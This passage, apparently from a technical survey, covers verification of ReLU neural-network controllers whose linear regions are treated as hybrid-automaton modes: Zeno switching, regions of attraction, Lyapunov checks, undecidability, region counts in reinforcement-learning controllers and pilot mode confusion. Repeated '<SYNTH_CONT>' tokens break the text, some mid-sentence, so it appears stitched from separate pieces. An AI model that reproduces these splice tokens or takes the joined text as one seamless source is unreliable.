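The local laws of two neighbouring regions give the same command on their shared face, because a neuron switches where its z is zero, and there it outputs zero whether it is counted as on or off. ReLU networks therefore satisfy this condition automatically, but for piecewise affine functions in general the definition has to require it, as it does in *ShardNet* (2026), a paper on training controllers under hard constraints.

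Shen (2014), in *Robust Non-Zenoness of Piecewise Affine Systems with Applications to Linear Complementarity Systems*, describes exactly how the dynamics can differ across a face. Suppose that the face lies on the plane c·x = γ, where c is a vector of length 1. If the state follows ẋ = A_i·x + a_i on one side and ẋ = A_j·x + a_j on the other, then there is a vector b for which

A_j = A_i + b·cᵀ and a_j = a_i − γ·b.

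The two rates of change differ by b·(c·x − γ), which is zero on the face and grows in proportion to the distance from it. Moving parallel to the face therefore changes both rates by the same amount, so the laws differ only in how they respond to movement across it.

The same algebra works for the command. When the cart crosses s = 1 from the middle region, the gain changes from (−0.5, −1) to (0, 0) and the offset from 0 to −1. Both formulas give a command of −1 at the line, so an operator would feel no jolt when the mode changes. The command's slope changes abruptly, because the command was falling as s rose and now stays constant.

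In a sampled loop, the command can still jump because the state moves between samples. In the example that starts at position 6.2, the command changes from −1 to +1 in one update, which is the largest change the controller can make. Sampling more often would make the changes smaller. But if a controller chooses from a fixed set of actions, its command jumps at a boundary however often it samples.

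### Can the controller switch infinitely often?

Some hybrid systems switch infinitely many times in a finite period, which is called Zeno behaviour. The standard example is an idealised bouncing ball. If its first bounce lasts one second and each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before, it completes infinitely many bounces in two seconds. A simulation that steps from switch to switch would never get past two seconds, and a display of modes would be meaningless.

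Le and Camlibel (2011) prove in *Continuous Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems do not Exhibit Zeno Behavior* that a system can't switch modes infinitely many times in finite time if it follows an affine law on each of finitely many polyhedra and the laws agree where the polyhedra meet. An affine plant under continuous feedback from a ReLU controller meets these conditions. Camlibel, Pang and Shen had earlier studied the case where every region is a cone in *Conewise Linear Systems*. This case includes a linear plant controlled by a ReLU network without biases.

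The last step of the argument assumes that the state stays in one region for some positive length of time just before any given moment, and in one region, possibly different, just after it. Every moment then lies in a small window of time in which the only possible switch is at that moment. Finitely many of these windows are enough to cover any finite period, so the number of switches in that period is finite. The hard part is proving that such windows exist, since a state on a boundary might in principle cross back and forth ever faster.

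When the command is continuous, the two laws agree on the boundary and give the same direction of motion there, so they can't push against each other. They would if the cart had continuous feedback but always received full command, −1 when s is positive and +1 when s is negative. The rate of change of s is 0.5·x2 + u, so at any speed below 2, s would fall when positive and rise when negative. Both laws would therefore push the state back to the line s = 0. An ideal controller would have to switch infinitely often to keep it there, and a real one would chatter.

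The theorem allows a very large number of switches. Shen proves the stronger result that, under mild conditions on the matrices and regions, a single limit on the number of switches in a given period holds for a whole family of systems. This limit helps when the engineer knows the plant's parameters, such as the mass of the cart, only approximately.

Le (2013), in *Piecewise affine dynamical systems*, states the result for systems without inputs. Time-varying reference signals are inputs, and *Non-Zenoness of piecewise affine dynamical systems and affine complementarity systems with inputs* extends the result to inputs that are piecewise real-analytic, such as steps, ramps and sine waves. It does not cover arbitrary disturbances, such as the term e in the automata of Abate and colleagues, which could push the state back and forth across a boundary without limit. A sampled controller can't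 show Zeno behaviour, because it changes mode at most once per sample.

### Nonlinear plants

If the plant is nonlinear, the controller still follows an exact affine law in each region, but the machine's motion is no longer affine. For a pendulum whose velocity follows ẋ2 = sin(x1) + u, the closed loop in region i has

ẋ2 = sin(x1) + K_i·x + d_i.

With continuous feedback, the modes, invariants and guards are the same as before. The formula A + B·K_i no longer applies, and tools that require affine dynamics, such as SpaceEx, can't analyse the automaton. With a sampled controller, there is usually no exact formula for the next state either.

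The command remains continuous, and most of what is known about switching still applies. Shen credits the mathematician Sussmann with extending the finite bound on switches to continuous systems whose pieces are analytic functions, such as polynomials, exponentials and sines. *Robust non-Zenoness of piecewise analytic systems with applications to complementarity systems* shows that, locally, one bound can hold for a range of initial states and parameters. Both results require smoothness that a water tank's dynamics lack when the tank is empty, because the outflow depends on the square root of the water level.

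An engineer who wants affine modes can replace the plant's nonlinear part with affine pieces and an error term. The pieces may be triangles in a regular mesh or the regions of a trained network, and the network can need far fewer pieces for a similar error. For the jet engine model, Abate and colleagues obtained an error bound of 1.33 from a mesh with 8 pieces and 0.083 from one with 128. Networks with one layer of ten neurons averaged nine regions and an error bound of 0.11.

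Each overlap between a piece of the plant and a region of the controller then becomes a mode. Nine plant pieces and 100 controller regions could give up to 900 modes, although many pairs may not overlap. The commands in this automaton are still exact, but the motion is only approximate. Training one network on the whole closed loop instead might require fewer modes. But those modes would come from the new network, so their boundaries need not match the places where the controller changes its law.

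## What can the automaton prove, and when is it too large?

A list of regions can support proofs about how a machine behaves from all starting states, while simulation can show only that it behaves well from the ones someone tried. Inside a region, the next state is an affine function of the current one, and affine functions map polyhedra to polyhedra, so a program can follow whole sets of states at once, forward or backward in time.

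### Growing a region of attraction

The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the machine settles there. Vincent and Schwager compute part of this region for discrete-time systems by working backward from the equilibrium, a method that control theorists had already developed for piecewise affine systems.

The first step is to find the equilibria. If the closed loop in region i is x⁺ = M_i·x + m_i, an equilibrium is a solution of (I − M_i)x = m_i that lies inside region i. It is stable if every eigenvalue of M_i has modulus below 1. The cart's only equilibrium is the target, which lies in the proportional region. The eigenvalues there have modulus 0.5, so the target is stable.

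The second step is to find a seed, a set around the equilibrium that the state never leaves as it converges. Under the proportional law, successive values of s satisfy

s⁺⁺ = 0.75·s⁺ − 0.25·s.

If s and s⁺ both lie between −1 and 1, then so do s⁺⁺ and all later values, because the coefficients that give s⁺⁺ from s⁺ and s have absolute values 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1. The seed is therefore the set where |s| ≤ 1 and |0.25·x2 − 0.125·x1| ≤ 1. In (position, velocity) coordinates, this is a parallelogram with corners at (5, −1.5), (−3, 2.5), (−5, 1.5) and (3, −2.5).

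The third step is to find, in every region, the states whose next state lies in the seed. If the inequalities Fx ≤ g describe the seed, these states satisfy

(F·M_i)x ≤ g − F·m_i

together with the inequalities of region i. For the cart, each full-command region contributes a triangle. One has corners at (5, −1.5), (−3, 2.5) and (6, −0.5), so it shares an edge with the parallelogram, and the other is its mirror image through the target. The total area grows from 16 to 28.

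The program then repeats the third step with the enlarged set. For a cart at rest, the seed covers starting points up to 2 units from the target, one backward step extends this to 4.5, and a second extends it to 6. The run that starts 10 units away needs seven backward steps because it takes seven steps to reach the proportional law and stay in it. Every intermediate set is a valid region of attraction, so an engineer can stop after any backward step.

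The search is faster if the closed-loop map is a homeomorphism, meaning it is continuous and has a continuous inverse. The states that lead into a connected set then also form a connected set, so the program only has to explore the neighbours of pieces it has already found. Vincent and Schwager test for this using the determinants of the top-left blocks of the matrices M_i. The map passes if, for each block size, these determinants are nonzero and have the same sign in all regions. For the cart, they are 1 and 1 under full command, and 0.75 and 0.25 under the proportional law. All are positive, so its map passes, which is why the triangles had to touch the parallelogram.

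### Three case studies

Vincent and Schwager applied these tools to three learned models.

| Model | What the network computes | Regions | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | the next state, from 2 state variables | 248 | region of attraction, 10 steps back | 1 minute |
| Pendulum | the next state, from 2 state variables and a torque | 217 | control invariant set of 958 polyhedra | 10 hours |
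| Taxiing aircraft | the whole closed loop, from 2 state variables | 93,298 | two regions of attraction, 51 steps back, 13,805 polyhedra in total | 44 hours for the list of regions alone |

The van der Pol oscillator is a standard nonlinear test problem. Vincent and Schwager ran it in reverse time, so that states inside a closed curve settle at the origin. To look ten steps back at once, they chained ten copies of the network into a single network with 33,946 regions. The map passed the determinant test, so the program visited only 2,735 of them. Without this shortcut, the computation took 16 minutes.

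In the pendulum example, the control invariant set contains the states from which some available torque can always keep the state inside the set. The motor could supply at most 5 newton-metres, about half the torque needed to hold this pendulum horizontal. The program started with the whole domain and repeatedly removed states from which no available torque could keep the pendulum in the remaining set. It stopped after 61 rounds, when there were no more states to remove. The resulting set has three separate parts. In the middle part, the motor can keep the pendulum from swinging all the way down. In the other two, it can keep the pendulum to one side of the bottom but can't bring it upright.

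Only the third model includes a controller. A network steers a taxiing aircraft towards the runway's centreline using images from a camera on the wing. Vincent and Schwager joined it to a network that predicts the image from the aircraft's position and heading, and to another that predicts the motion. They found two stable equilibria and an unstable one. At most one of the three can be on the centreline with the aircraft pointing straight ahead, so from some starting states the modelled aircraft settles somewhere else. Someone running only a few simulations might easily miss this. But the regions come from all three networks, so many of their boundaries may not mark a change in the controller's law.

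An incomplete list can also show that a controller is unsafe. Vincent and Schwager tested networks with 300 neurons that advise drones on avoiding collisions. The rule was never to output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For two networks that broke the rule, marching found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while three other exact tools took between 0.7 and 6.7 seconds. For two that obeyed it, marching took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the fastest other tool, because it had to finish the search.

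### Sets that the machine never leaves

Jouret and colleagues check whether a machine with a linear plant and continuous feedback can ever leave a given safe set. They use Nagumo's theorem, which implies that the state stays inside if the motion points inward or along the border at every border point. The outward speed is an affine function of the state on each part of a flat face that lies in one region, so it is greatest at a corner of that part, and checking the corners of every part is enough. The condition is also necessary, so a failed check proves that some motion leaves the set.

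With continuous feedback, the cart passes this test on the parallelogram where |x1 + x2| ≤ 1 and |x2| ≤ 1. For example, at the corner with position 0 and velocity 1, the command is −1, so x1 + x2 changes at the rate 1 − 1 = 0 and the state moves along the border. If both bounds are doubled, the corner moves to velocity 2. The command there is still −1 because the controller has reached its limit, so x1 + x2 grows at the rate 2 − 1 = 1 and the state leaves the set.

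The program skips regions that don't touch the border. Jouret and colleagues timed it on controllers for a simulated robot avoiding two obstacles in the plane. It processed 125 regions in 28 seconds with 32 neurons, and 1,835 regions in 76 minutes with 512 neurons. The number of regions roughly doubled each time the width did, which is consistent with counting regions along a one-dimensional border. Adding state variables increased both the number of regions and the running time more steeply. For a row of wagons joined by springs, with 16 neurons throughout, the count rose from 37 regions with two state variables to 8,120 with eight, and the time rose from 6 seconds to 27 minutes.

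The result holds for all future time, but only for a controller that updates continuously. A sampled controller could overshoot the border between updates.

### Functions that have to fall

Another way to prove that a machine settles is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every motion. For the cart under the proportional law,

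V = 2·x1² + 3·x1·x2 + 2·x2²

works perfectly, because each step reduces it to exactly a quarter of its previous value. It fails under full command. In the run that starts 10 units from the target, the cart passes through position 0.375 and velocity −1.75, and the next step raises V from 4.44 to 4.63. The cart still settles, so the fault lies with V. A piecewise Lyapunov function avoids this kind of problem by using a different formula in each region.

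Yarbrough and colleagues use a ReLU network V as the Lyapunov function, so the regions their program lists are those of V, not the controller. Inside a region V is affine, so its smallest value is at a corner, and the program can confirm that V is positive by checking the corners. The gradient of V is also constant there, so the program can show that V decreases by checking the direction of motion against one fixed vector. If a check fails, the program returns the state where it failed for further training. In one example, a candidate with eight neurons had 16 regions, ten of which contained violations.

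The proof requires closed-loop dynamics with continuous derivatives. A smooth neural controller can meet this condition, but a ReLU controller generally doesn't, because its gain jumps from one region to the next. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a candidate is co-NP-complete. No known method is fast in every case, although a violation is quick to confirm once found.

*Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* builds the first two properties into the formula

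V = max(0, α_1·x, α_2·x, …) − max(β_1·x, β_2·x, …).

Tropical geometry replaces addition with taking a maximum and multiplication with addition, and it can describe any ReLU network as a difference of two such maxima. The method ties the vectors β to the vectors α so that the Lyapunov function V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, then searches for vectors that make V decrease. The largest example is a model of a virus spreading through a network, with ten state variables and two hidden layers of 24 neurons. The search took 67 minutes, and the resulting V has at most 22 different gradients. For an eight-variable version with a neural controller in the loop, the search took under five minutes.

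These proofs apply to a network fitted to the dynamics. In the ten-variable case the fitting error was about 10% on average, and the method sets no upper limit on it, so a proof for the fitted network doesn't carry over to the original model. Abate and colleagues certify the largest possible error, which allows their proofs to carry over.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Abate and colleagues note that verifying hybrid systems is unsolvable in general. This is true even of piecewise affine systems, because they can simulate a computer. Suppose a coordinate x stores a list of bits as base-four digits, with 1 standing for a zero bit and 3 for a one bit. The first bit is zero if x is between 1/4 and 1/2, and one if x is between 3/4 and 1. Removing a leading zero bit changes x to 4x − 1, and adding one in front changes x to x/4 + 1/4. The system can therefore read a bit by checking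 which region the state is in, and change a bit by applying an affine law.

Two such lists can serve as the two halves of a computer's memory tape, and another number can record which instruction comes next. The program stops when the state enters a particular region. A general method for deciding whether the state ever reaches that region could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. The gaps between the digit ranges let the laws be joined continuously, so a ReLU network can compute this map. The problem is undecidable even for a linear plant, because with x⁺ = u the closed loop is the network itself. It can also be undecidable whether every starting state settles at an equilibrium.

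This result rules out a single method that settles every case, but the cart shows that particular systems can be easy. Questions about a fixed number of steps are always decidable in principle, because only finitely many sequences of regions are possible. Checking a proposed invariant set, as Jouret and colleagues do, also ends with a definite answer. The search for such a set or for a Lyapunov function may go on forever, and an unsuccessful search doesn't show that the machine is unsafe. The construction behind the result needs numbers with unlimited digits, and sensor noise and rounding would destroy that precision in a real controller.

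Treating regions as modes therefore doesn't guarantee predictable behaviour, even when the list of modes is short. The number of regions in the construction depends on the number of instructions in the program, not on how long it runs. An operator could know every mode and transition and still have no general way to work out where the machine will end up.

### The practical ceiling

In practice, the automaton's size is a problem long before undecidability is. Abate and colleagues base their figure of about a hundred modes on the 2021 report of an annual competition for verification tools, so newer tools may do better. They found that a large number of modes was a significant challenge for SpaceEx. Flow*, another tool for analysing hybrid automata, also had trouble with the number of modes in theirs.

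The formula for one hidden layer gives 92 regions for a controller with two inputs and 13 neurons, and 99 for a controller with four inputs and only seven neurons. Most trained controllers are far larger. A small operating domain may contain only a few of the regions, but an engineer can't assume that it will.

Modes require a lot of computation because they split sets of states. If a set overlaps five regions, the tool has to track five pieces, each with its own law, and after the next step each piece may overlap several regions again.

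The number of regions in the taxiing model was almost a thousand times this limit. Vincent and Schwager could handle the model because their methods were designed for piecewise affine maps and it had only two state variables. They estimated that earlier methods for finding regions of attraction could handle around a thousand regions. For the taxiing model, one standard way of computing a piecewise Lyapunov function would have required a linear program with about 400,000 variables.

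### Proofs without a list of regions

A verifier can avoid the list by describing each neuron separately. Suppose that a neuron's z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number h. Then y = ReLU(z) exactly when some t, equal to 0 or 1, satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·t and y ≤ z − l·(1 − t).

With t = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z. With t = 0, the first and third force y to be zero. The t's of all the neurons form the activation pattern, so N binary variables describe every region without listing them. A solver for mixed-integer programs, which contain real-valued and whole-number variables, can then search for a state that violates the property. It can rule out many patterns at once by showing that no violation is possible even if some t's take values between 0 and 1.

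*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses this encoding to search for quadratic Lyapunov functions. One program generates a candidate function, and the solver searches for the state where it rises most. For the V above, the solver could return a state like the one at position 0.375. The first program then has to generate a function that doesn't rise at that state, and the two steps repeat. If no quadratic function satisfies all the conditions collected so far, no quadratic Lyapunov function exists for the closed loop in the chosen domain.

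Chen and colleagues examine only one region directly. They exclude a small box around the equilibrium from the solver's search and use the eigenvalues of the local law inside that box instead.

Hybrid zonotopes apply the same idea to whole sets of states. A hybrid zonotope describes a set by linear equations in continuous variables that range from −1 to 1 and binary variables that are either −1 or 1. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues prove in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) that one binary variable per neuron is enough to represent a network exactly. Following a closed loop for k steps takes k·N binary variables, where N is the number of neurons, so the description grows only linearly with k.

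Ortiz and colleagues' control example uses the same plant as the cart. A network with 12 neurons imitates a model predictive controller and has 32 regions. They followed a small square of starting states for five steps and showed that all of them end in a target square. There are 32^5, or about 34 million, conceivable sequences of five regions, but only eight occur from those starting states.

A controller with 128 neurons needs only 128 binary variables however many inputs it has, but in the worst case the solver still has to work through an exponential number of patterns. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) therefore lets the user limit the number of binary variables. Neurons that never switch don't need one. For some of the others, whose inputs lie between l and h, the method replaces the graph of ReLU with a triangle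 that contains it, with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (h, h). A smaller triangle adds fewer false values, so Zhang and Xu rank the neurons by a score based on its area. The resulting set contains every state that the machine can reach and possibly some that it can't, so a proof of safety is still valid, but an apparent violation may be false.

Regions can therefore be useful to a verifier without being shown to a person. Mixed-integer methods represent them as combinations of binary variables, and the solver rules out most of these combinations many at a time. Yarbrough and colleagues list regions explicitly, but these are regions of a Lyapunov function, so an operator couldn't use them to tell which law the controller is following. Vincent and Schwager merge polyhedra at every backward step to limit their number, so the pieces of the final set may not match the controller's regions.

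An operator could use the result. For the taxiing aircraft, it might be a map of positions and headings, with one colour for each of the two equilibria and a third for states whose outcome the proof does not determine. The map would show where the modelled aircraft will end up, which none of the 93,298 local laws shows by itself.

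## How many regions does a controller pass through while it runs?

A locomotion controller can have around 10^20 regions, but its robot visits only a tiny fraction of them in any one run. If it visited only a few dozen, an engineer could name those and largely ignore the rest. In 2022, Cohan and colleagues counted the regions that trained controllers pass through, in what they believed was the first detailed study of such regions in reinforcement learning. They wanted to know whether training puts more regions where the robot spends its time, which would allow finer control there, but their counts also show how many regions an engineer would have to name.

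### Counting the crossings

A machine can return to a region it left earlier, so Cohan and colleagues count both the transitions between regions and the distinct regions visited in each run. For example, with the padded cart controller, a cart that starts at rest 10 units from the target passes through all five regions on its way there. It then keeps crossing the line s = 0 as it settles, which adds transitions but no new regions.

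A simulation records the state only once per time step. To find the boundaries between two successive states p and q, Cohan and colleagues join them with a straight line,

p + t(q − p), with t running from 0 to 1.

Along this line, the z of every first-layer neuron is an affine function of t. If z has the value z_p at one end and z_q at the other, and these have opposite signs, the neuron switches at

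t = z_p/(z_p − z_q).

The program then splits the line further, layer by layer, much as Robinson and colleagues split the whole input space. This finds every region on the line exactly, and it is feasible even with 17 inputs because the program searches along only one dimension.

In the run from 8.2 units away, the original cart controller skips the proportional law. Between the samples before and after the skip, the first neuron's z changes from 2.1 to −0.15 and the second neuron's from 0.1 to −2.15. The line between these samples crosses the second neuron's boundary at t = 0.04 and the first neuron's at t = 0.93. The method therefore counts two transitions, into the proportional region and out again, although the controller gives no proportional command there.

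### What training changed

Cohan and colleagues trained controllers for four simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Walker, Swimmer and Ant) using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They used 18 network layouts, with 32, 48, 64, 96, 128 or 192 neurons in one to four layers. They trained each combination of body and layout with five random seeds, for a total of 360 runs of two million time steps each.

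They chose networks large enough to learn the tasks, but the final scores ranged from 683 to 6,066 for Walker and from 3,406 to 6,679 for HalfCheetah, their main example.

A controller's path changes as it learns, which makes counts of region transitions from different stages of training hard to compare. Cohan and colleagues therefore used the fully trained controller's path throughout, and counted the region transitions along it for the network at each earlier stage. For HalfCheetah, the count rose gradually by about 50% during training.

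Longer paths and larger networks both lead to more crossings, so they also computed a density,

ρ = R_T/(N·L),

where R_T is the number of transitions, N the number of neurons and L the length of the path in the input space. The densities of the different networks agreed to within about 30%. On a path of given length, a controller with twice as many neurons therefore makes roughly twice as many transitions. Deeper networks had slightly higher densities. This broadly matches the average-case results for random networks, in which the number of neurons matters much more than their arrangement.

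Regions were not much finer around the states the simulated body visits under its controller. When it took random actions instead, the density of regions along its path was in the same range. The team also counted regions on planes through three states, for a HalfCheetah controller with two layers of 32 neurons. A plane through states from the trained controller's path crossed 1,365 regions before training and 1,467 after. On a plane through states from a random-action path, the count fell from 1,708 to 1,394. The states on the trained path tended to lie in the larger regions of the plane.

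The number of transitions along the path the controller followed at each stage started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off. The path became much longer as the body learned to run, and the density of transitions along it fell.

An earlier project report, Cohan's *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), suggested a stronger effect. Cohan trained small controllers to move an object along a line to a target, using only position and velocity as inputs. In pictures of the state space, the regions became visibly finer near the target and along the path. One network with eight neurons had 14 regions in the window shown, and the path visited nine of them. This finding and that of the 2022 study may both be correct, since a path can cover much of a two-dimensional window but very little of a 17-dimensional space. The 2022 study is the better guide to larger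 machines because it used exact counts on four harder tasks.

### Other algorithms and tasks

Cohan and colleagues repeated the experiment with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the controller for keeping its actions varied. Densities started high, dropped sharply and then rose as they had with PPO. Trained paths and random-action paths again had similar densities, although Swimmer behaved differently from the other bodies.

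Running and swimming are cyclic, so the team also trained a controller to land a simulated spacecraft (the LunarLander task). The number of transitions along the final path again rose gradually during training.

For each of the 18 layouts, Cohan and colleagues also recorded 500 runs of a trained HalfCheetah controller and trained a new network of the same layout to copy its actions. The copies made far fewer transitions, at most about 8,000 per run compared with about 50,000 for the originals, and the usual rise during training did not appear. Cohan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The copies were trained on data from the whole task from the beginning, while the originals had to build on regions formed during early exploration, and the two kinds of network also started from different random weights. The copies' paths were also much shorter, so the lower count doesn't necessarily mean that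 their regions were larger. Still, an engineer might get fewer mode changes by training a new network to imitate a finished controller.

### Tens of thousands of regions in one run

The study plots its absolute counts as curves, so the numbers in the table are approximate. They are the highest values marked on the axes for PPO controllers with 32 to 128 neurons. A repeat visit is a transition into a region that the state has already visited in the same run.

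| Task | Transitions in one run | Repeat visits in one run |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Ant | 25,000 | 2,000 |
| Walker | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Swimmer | 7,000 | 3,000 |

In a single run, the HalfCheetah and Ant controllers each pass through roughly 20,000 or more distinct regions. Over 90% of Ant's transitions led to a region it had not yet visited in that run. The controllers use only a tiny fraction of their regions, as hoped, but a list of the regions they visit would still be thousands of times too long for a person to learn.

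The speed of the changes is also a problem. With standard settings, a HalfCheetah run has 1,000 time steps of 0.05 seconds each, so it lasts 50 seconds. With 50,000 transitions, the state enters a new region about 1,000 times per second, or 50 times between one command and the next.

People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, and longer to work out what a change of mode means. They therefore couldn't follow even four announced changes per second for long, and HalfCheetah's state changes region 1,000 times per second.

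LunarLander had far fewer transitions, up to about 600 along the final path. Its simulation normally runs at 50 steps per second and stops after 1,000 steps, so a landing lasts at most 20 seconds. Even over the full 20 seconds, 600 transitions would average 30 per second.

### Regions the controller acts on

These rates overstate how often the automaton of a sampled controller changes mode, because the controller never applies the local laws of regions that the line crosses between samples. HalfCheetah's controller acts once per time step, so it can change its law at most 20 times per second. That is a fiftieth of the transition rate but still too fast to follow.

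Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, counted only the regions in which the controller gave a command. They trained SAC controllers for Cheetah run, a similar running task from a different collection of simulations. In a run of 1,000 steps, a controller used about 950 different local laws, a new one at almost every step. At this task's usual time step of 0.01 seconds, that is about 95 new laws per second. These controllers appear to have had two layers of 1,024 neurons, far more than any in the 2022 study.

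A repetitive movement returns to few of its earlier regions. Two strides that look alike still differ slightly in joint angles and speeds, and with thousands of boundaries nearby, a small difference is probably enough to change the activation pattern.

Smaller networks pass through fewer regions, but they also score lower on this task. Wabartha and Pineau trained SAC controllers with one to three layers of 2 to 256 neurons, using ten seeds for each size and recording ten runs per seed. The largest networks scored about 800. Controllers needed at least 200 distinct regions per run to reach 700, and those that used fewer than 100 barely exceeded 600. Networks with a single layer of four neurons used about four to ten regions, few enough for a person to learn, but scored only around 385 to 430.

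They also tried to reduce the number of regions by penalising large weights during training, which tends to push unneeded weights to zero. In the network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, a weak penalty left more than 900 regions in each run. A stronger penalty left only one region, but the score fell to 0.8 because the controller had failed to learn the task. No penalty they tried gave both a small number of regions and a good score.

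Other tasks may need fewer regions. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) deliberately train small controllers and translate each one into a decision tree like the one Logemann and Veith give for a simulated car. On several control problems, the translated controllers performed at least as well as those from other methods that produce controllers as programs, and often much better. This is encouraging for simple machines, though it doesn't show how much better a larger network would have performed.

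The time step also limits how often a controller can change its law. A controller that adjusts a heating system once a minute can do so at most once a minute, however many regions it has. An operator would have time to read each announcement, but would still have to know what the new law meant.

### What a recorded run leaves out

Cohan and colleagues computed only the mean density for each path, which can hide quiet periods when the controller crosses few boundaries. They suggest studying how densities vary. A controller might stay in one region for several seconds and then cross hundreds of boundaries in a short burst, for instance when a foot hits the ground. An operator could follow the mode display during the quiet periods, but it would become unreadable during the bursts.

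Counting activation patterns also gives every boundary equal weight, even though crossing some of them may change the local control law too little to noticeably affect the machine's motion.

Recorded runs also leave out rare situations, which is a more serious omission. A run of a trained robot on flat ground contains no shove from the side, no broken sensor and possibly no stumble. A list of modes built from such runs would leave out the regions the controller enters when something goes wrong, which is when an operator most needs to know what it will do. The random-action paths suggest that the state space away from the usual path is divided about as finely as the space along it. A robot pushed off its usual path could therefore pass through hundreds of unlisted regions within a second.

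## Do the regions correspond to what an operator would call a mode?

A simulated robot can change region a thousand times per second while an observer would say only that it is running. Whether its regions could still serve as modes depends on what operators use modes for. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined this for decades, mostly on airliner flight decks.

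### What operators need from a mode

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with automation, use the term "mode awareness" for a supervisor's ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) traces mode confusion to inaccurate mental models, as do Bredereke and Lankenau. A useful list of modes is therefore one that people can learn correctly and use to predict what the automation will do.

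Announcing each mode change doesn't ensure that operators respond correctly. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes a flight simulator experiment in which researchers made the autopilot's vertical mode change without a command from the pilots. The display announced each change as usual, but 11 of the 12 pilots still strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues listed six design features that make mode confusion more likely: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, limits on the operator's authority, unintended side effects and a lack of appropriate feedback. Rodriguez, Leveson and others looked for such features in a realistic but partly invented descent controller for an airliner. If the airplane is too fast as it nears an altitude with a speed limit, the controller levels it off until its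 speed is 3 knots below the limit. This is an indirect mode change because the automation makes it without a command from the pilot. A speed warning appears on one screen, but the flight mode display doesn't change.

If regions were modes, nearly all mode changes would be indirect, because the active region changes when the state crosses a boundary. The main exception is when the operator causes a change by moving a target that the network receives as an input.

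The descent controller also behaves inconsistently. When the airplane is 5 knots too fast, the pilot gets a message to add drag and has to use the speed brakes. When it is 5 knots too slow, the pilot gets a matching message to reduce drag but doesn't need to act, because the controller will add thrust by itself if the speed falls further. A trained network can be inconsistent in the same way because ordinary training doesn't force it to treat mirror-image situations alike. The regions to the left and right of a target may therefore have different shapes and control laws.

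Rodriguez and colleagues also found several control modes in the design that the flight deck never displays. They think pilots clearly shouldn't have to know every internal mode, although a missing one can sometimes lead to an error. Regions could be internal modes of this kind, so we need a way to decide which internal distinctions an operator has to see. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal test for this, based on two criteria given in *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces*. The interface must be correct, meaning its indications and the training material let the user perform the specified tasks, and it should be succinct.

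### Forty-one modes on an Airbus

The test pilot Mark Walmsley counted 41 modes on the Airbus A320: 11 for engine thrust, 17 for the vertical flight path, 10 for the lateral flight path and three that combine them during landing (Evans, 2000, *Safety in Avionics*). Boeing researchers quoted by Rosenkrans put the figure for a typical airliner at about 25. They found that pilots miss 30 to 40% of mode changes, even though a green box appears briefly around each new mode. Boeing has presented a design for a future airliner that covers the whole flight with seven modes.

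Even small networks have more than 41 regions. A layer of nine neurons with two inputs normally has 46, and with three or more inputs, six neurons are enough. The HalfCheetah controllers pass through roughly 20,000 regions in a single run.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, because the A320's modes are spread over several lists that pilots learn separately. One thrust mode, one vertical mode and one lateral mode can be on at once, which gives 11 × 17 × 10 = 1,870 conceivable combinations, although many may never occur. An activation pattern can also be split into short lists, so a network with 128 neurons could be displayed as 128 on/off lights instead of 10^20 named regions. But pilots can use the A320's lists because each concerns something familiar, such as thrust or turning, whereas a light for a single neuron would usually mean nothing to anyone. The number of regions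 is therefore a serious problem mainly because the regions lack a structure people can learn.

### How much one neuron changes

Neighbouring regions often have very similar laws. In a network with one hidden layer, the gain matrix is K = VDW, where D has the activation pattern on its diagonal. When neuron k switches on, a single zero in D becomes a one. The gain and the offset then become

K_new = K_old + v_k·w_kᵀ and d_new = d_old + v_k·b_k,

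where v_k is the neuron's column of output weights, w_kᵀ its row of input weights and b_k its bias. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. To see how much the command changes, subtract the old law from the new one at the same state x:

v_k·(w_kᵀx + b_k) = v_k·z_k.

This is Shen's rule for how dynamics differ across a face, written in terms of the network's weights. The difference is zero on the boundary, and at a distance δ beyond it, its size is ‖v_k‖·‖w_k‖·δ, where the double bars denote length.

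The same subtraction works for deeper networks. Inside a region, the switching neuron's z is an affine function of the state with gradient g, and the later layers multiply the neuron's output by a weight vector v to give its contribution to the command. If no other neuron switches on the same face, the gain changes by v·gᵀ, which is again a rank-one matrix.

One neuron can still make a large difference in a small network. In the cart controller, the second neuron cancels the whole gain when it switches on at s = 1. Above that point, the command differs from the old law's by s − 1, which is only 0.1 at s = 1.1 but 2 at s = 3.

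In a larger network, each neuron supplies one of many terms in the gain. Suppose 64 of the 128 neurons in one layer are on and their terms are equal in size. If all the terms point the same way, switching one neuron changes the gain by about 1/64, or 2%. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and one term is about 1/8 the size of the total. Trained weights vary much more than this, so these figures are only a rough guide.

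Many small changes add up, though, and the state of a running HalfCheetah may cross 50 boundaries between one command and the next. The regions are like the short straight lines a plotter draws to make a curve, which can turn in a completely new direction without any single corner marking the turn.

### A similar controller without any regions

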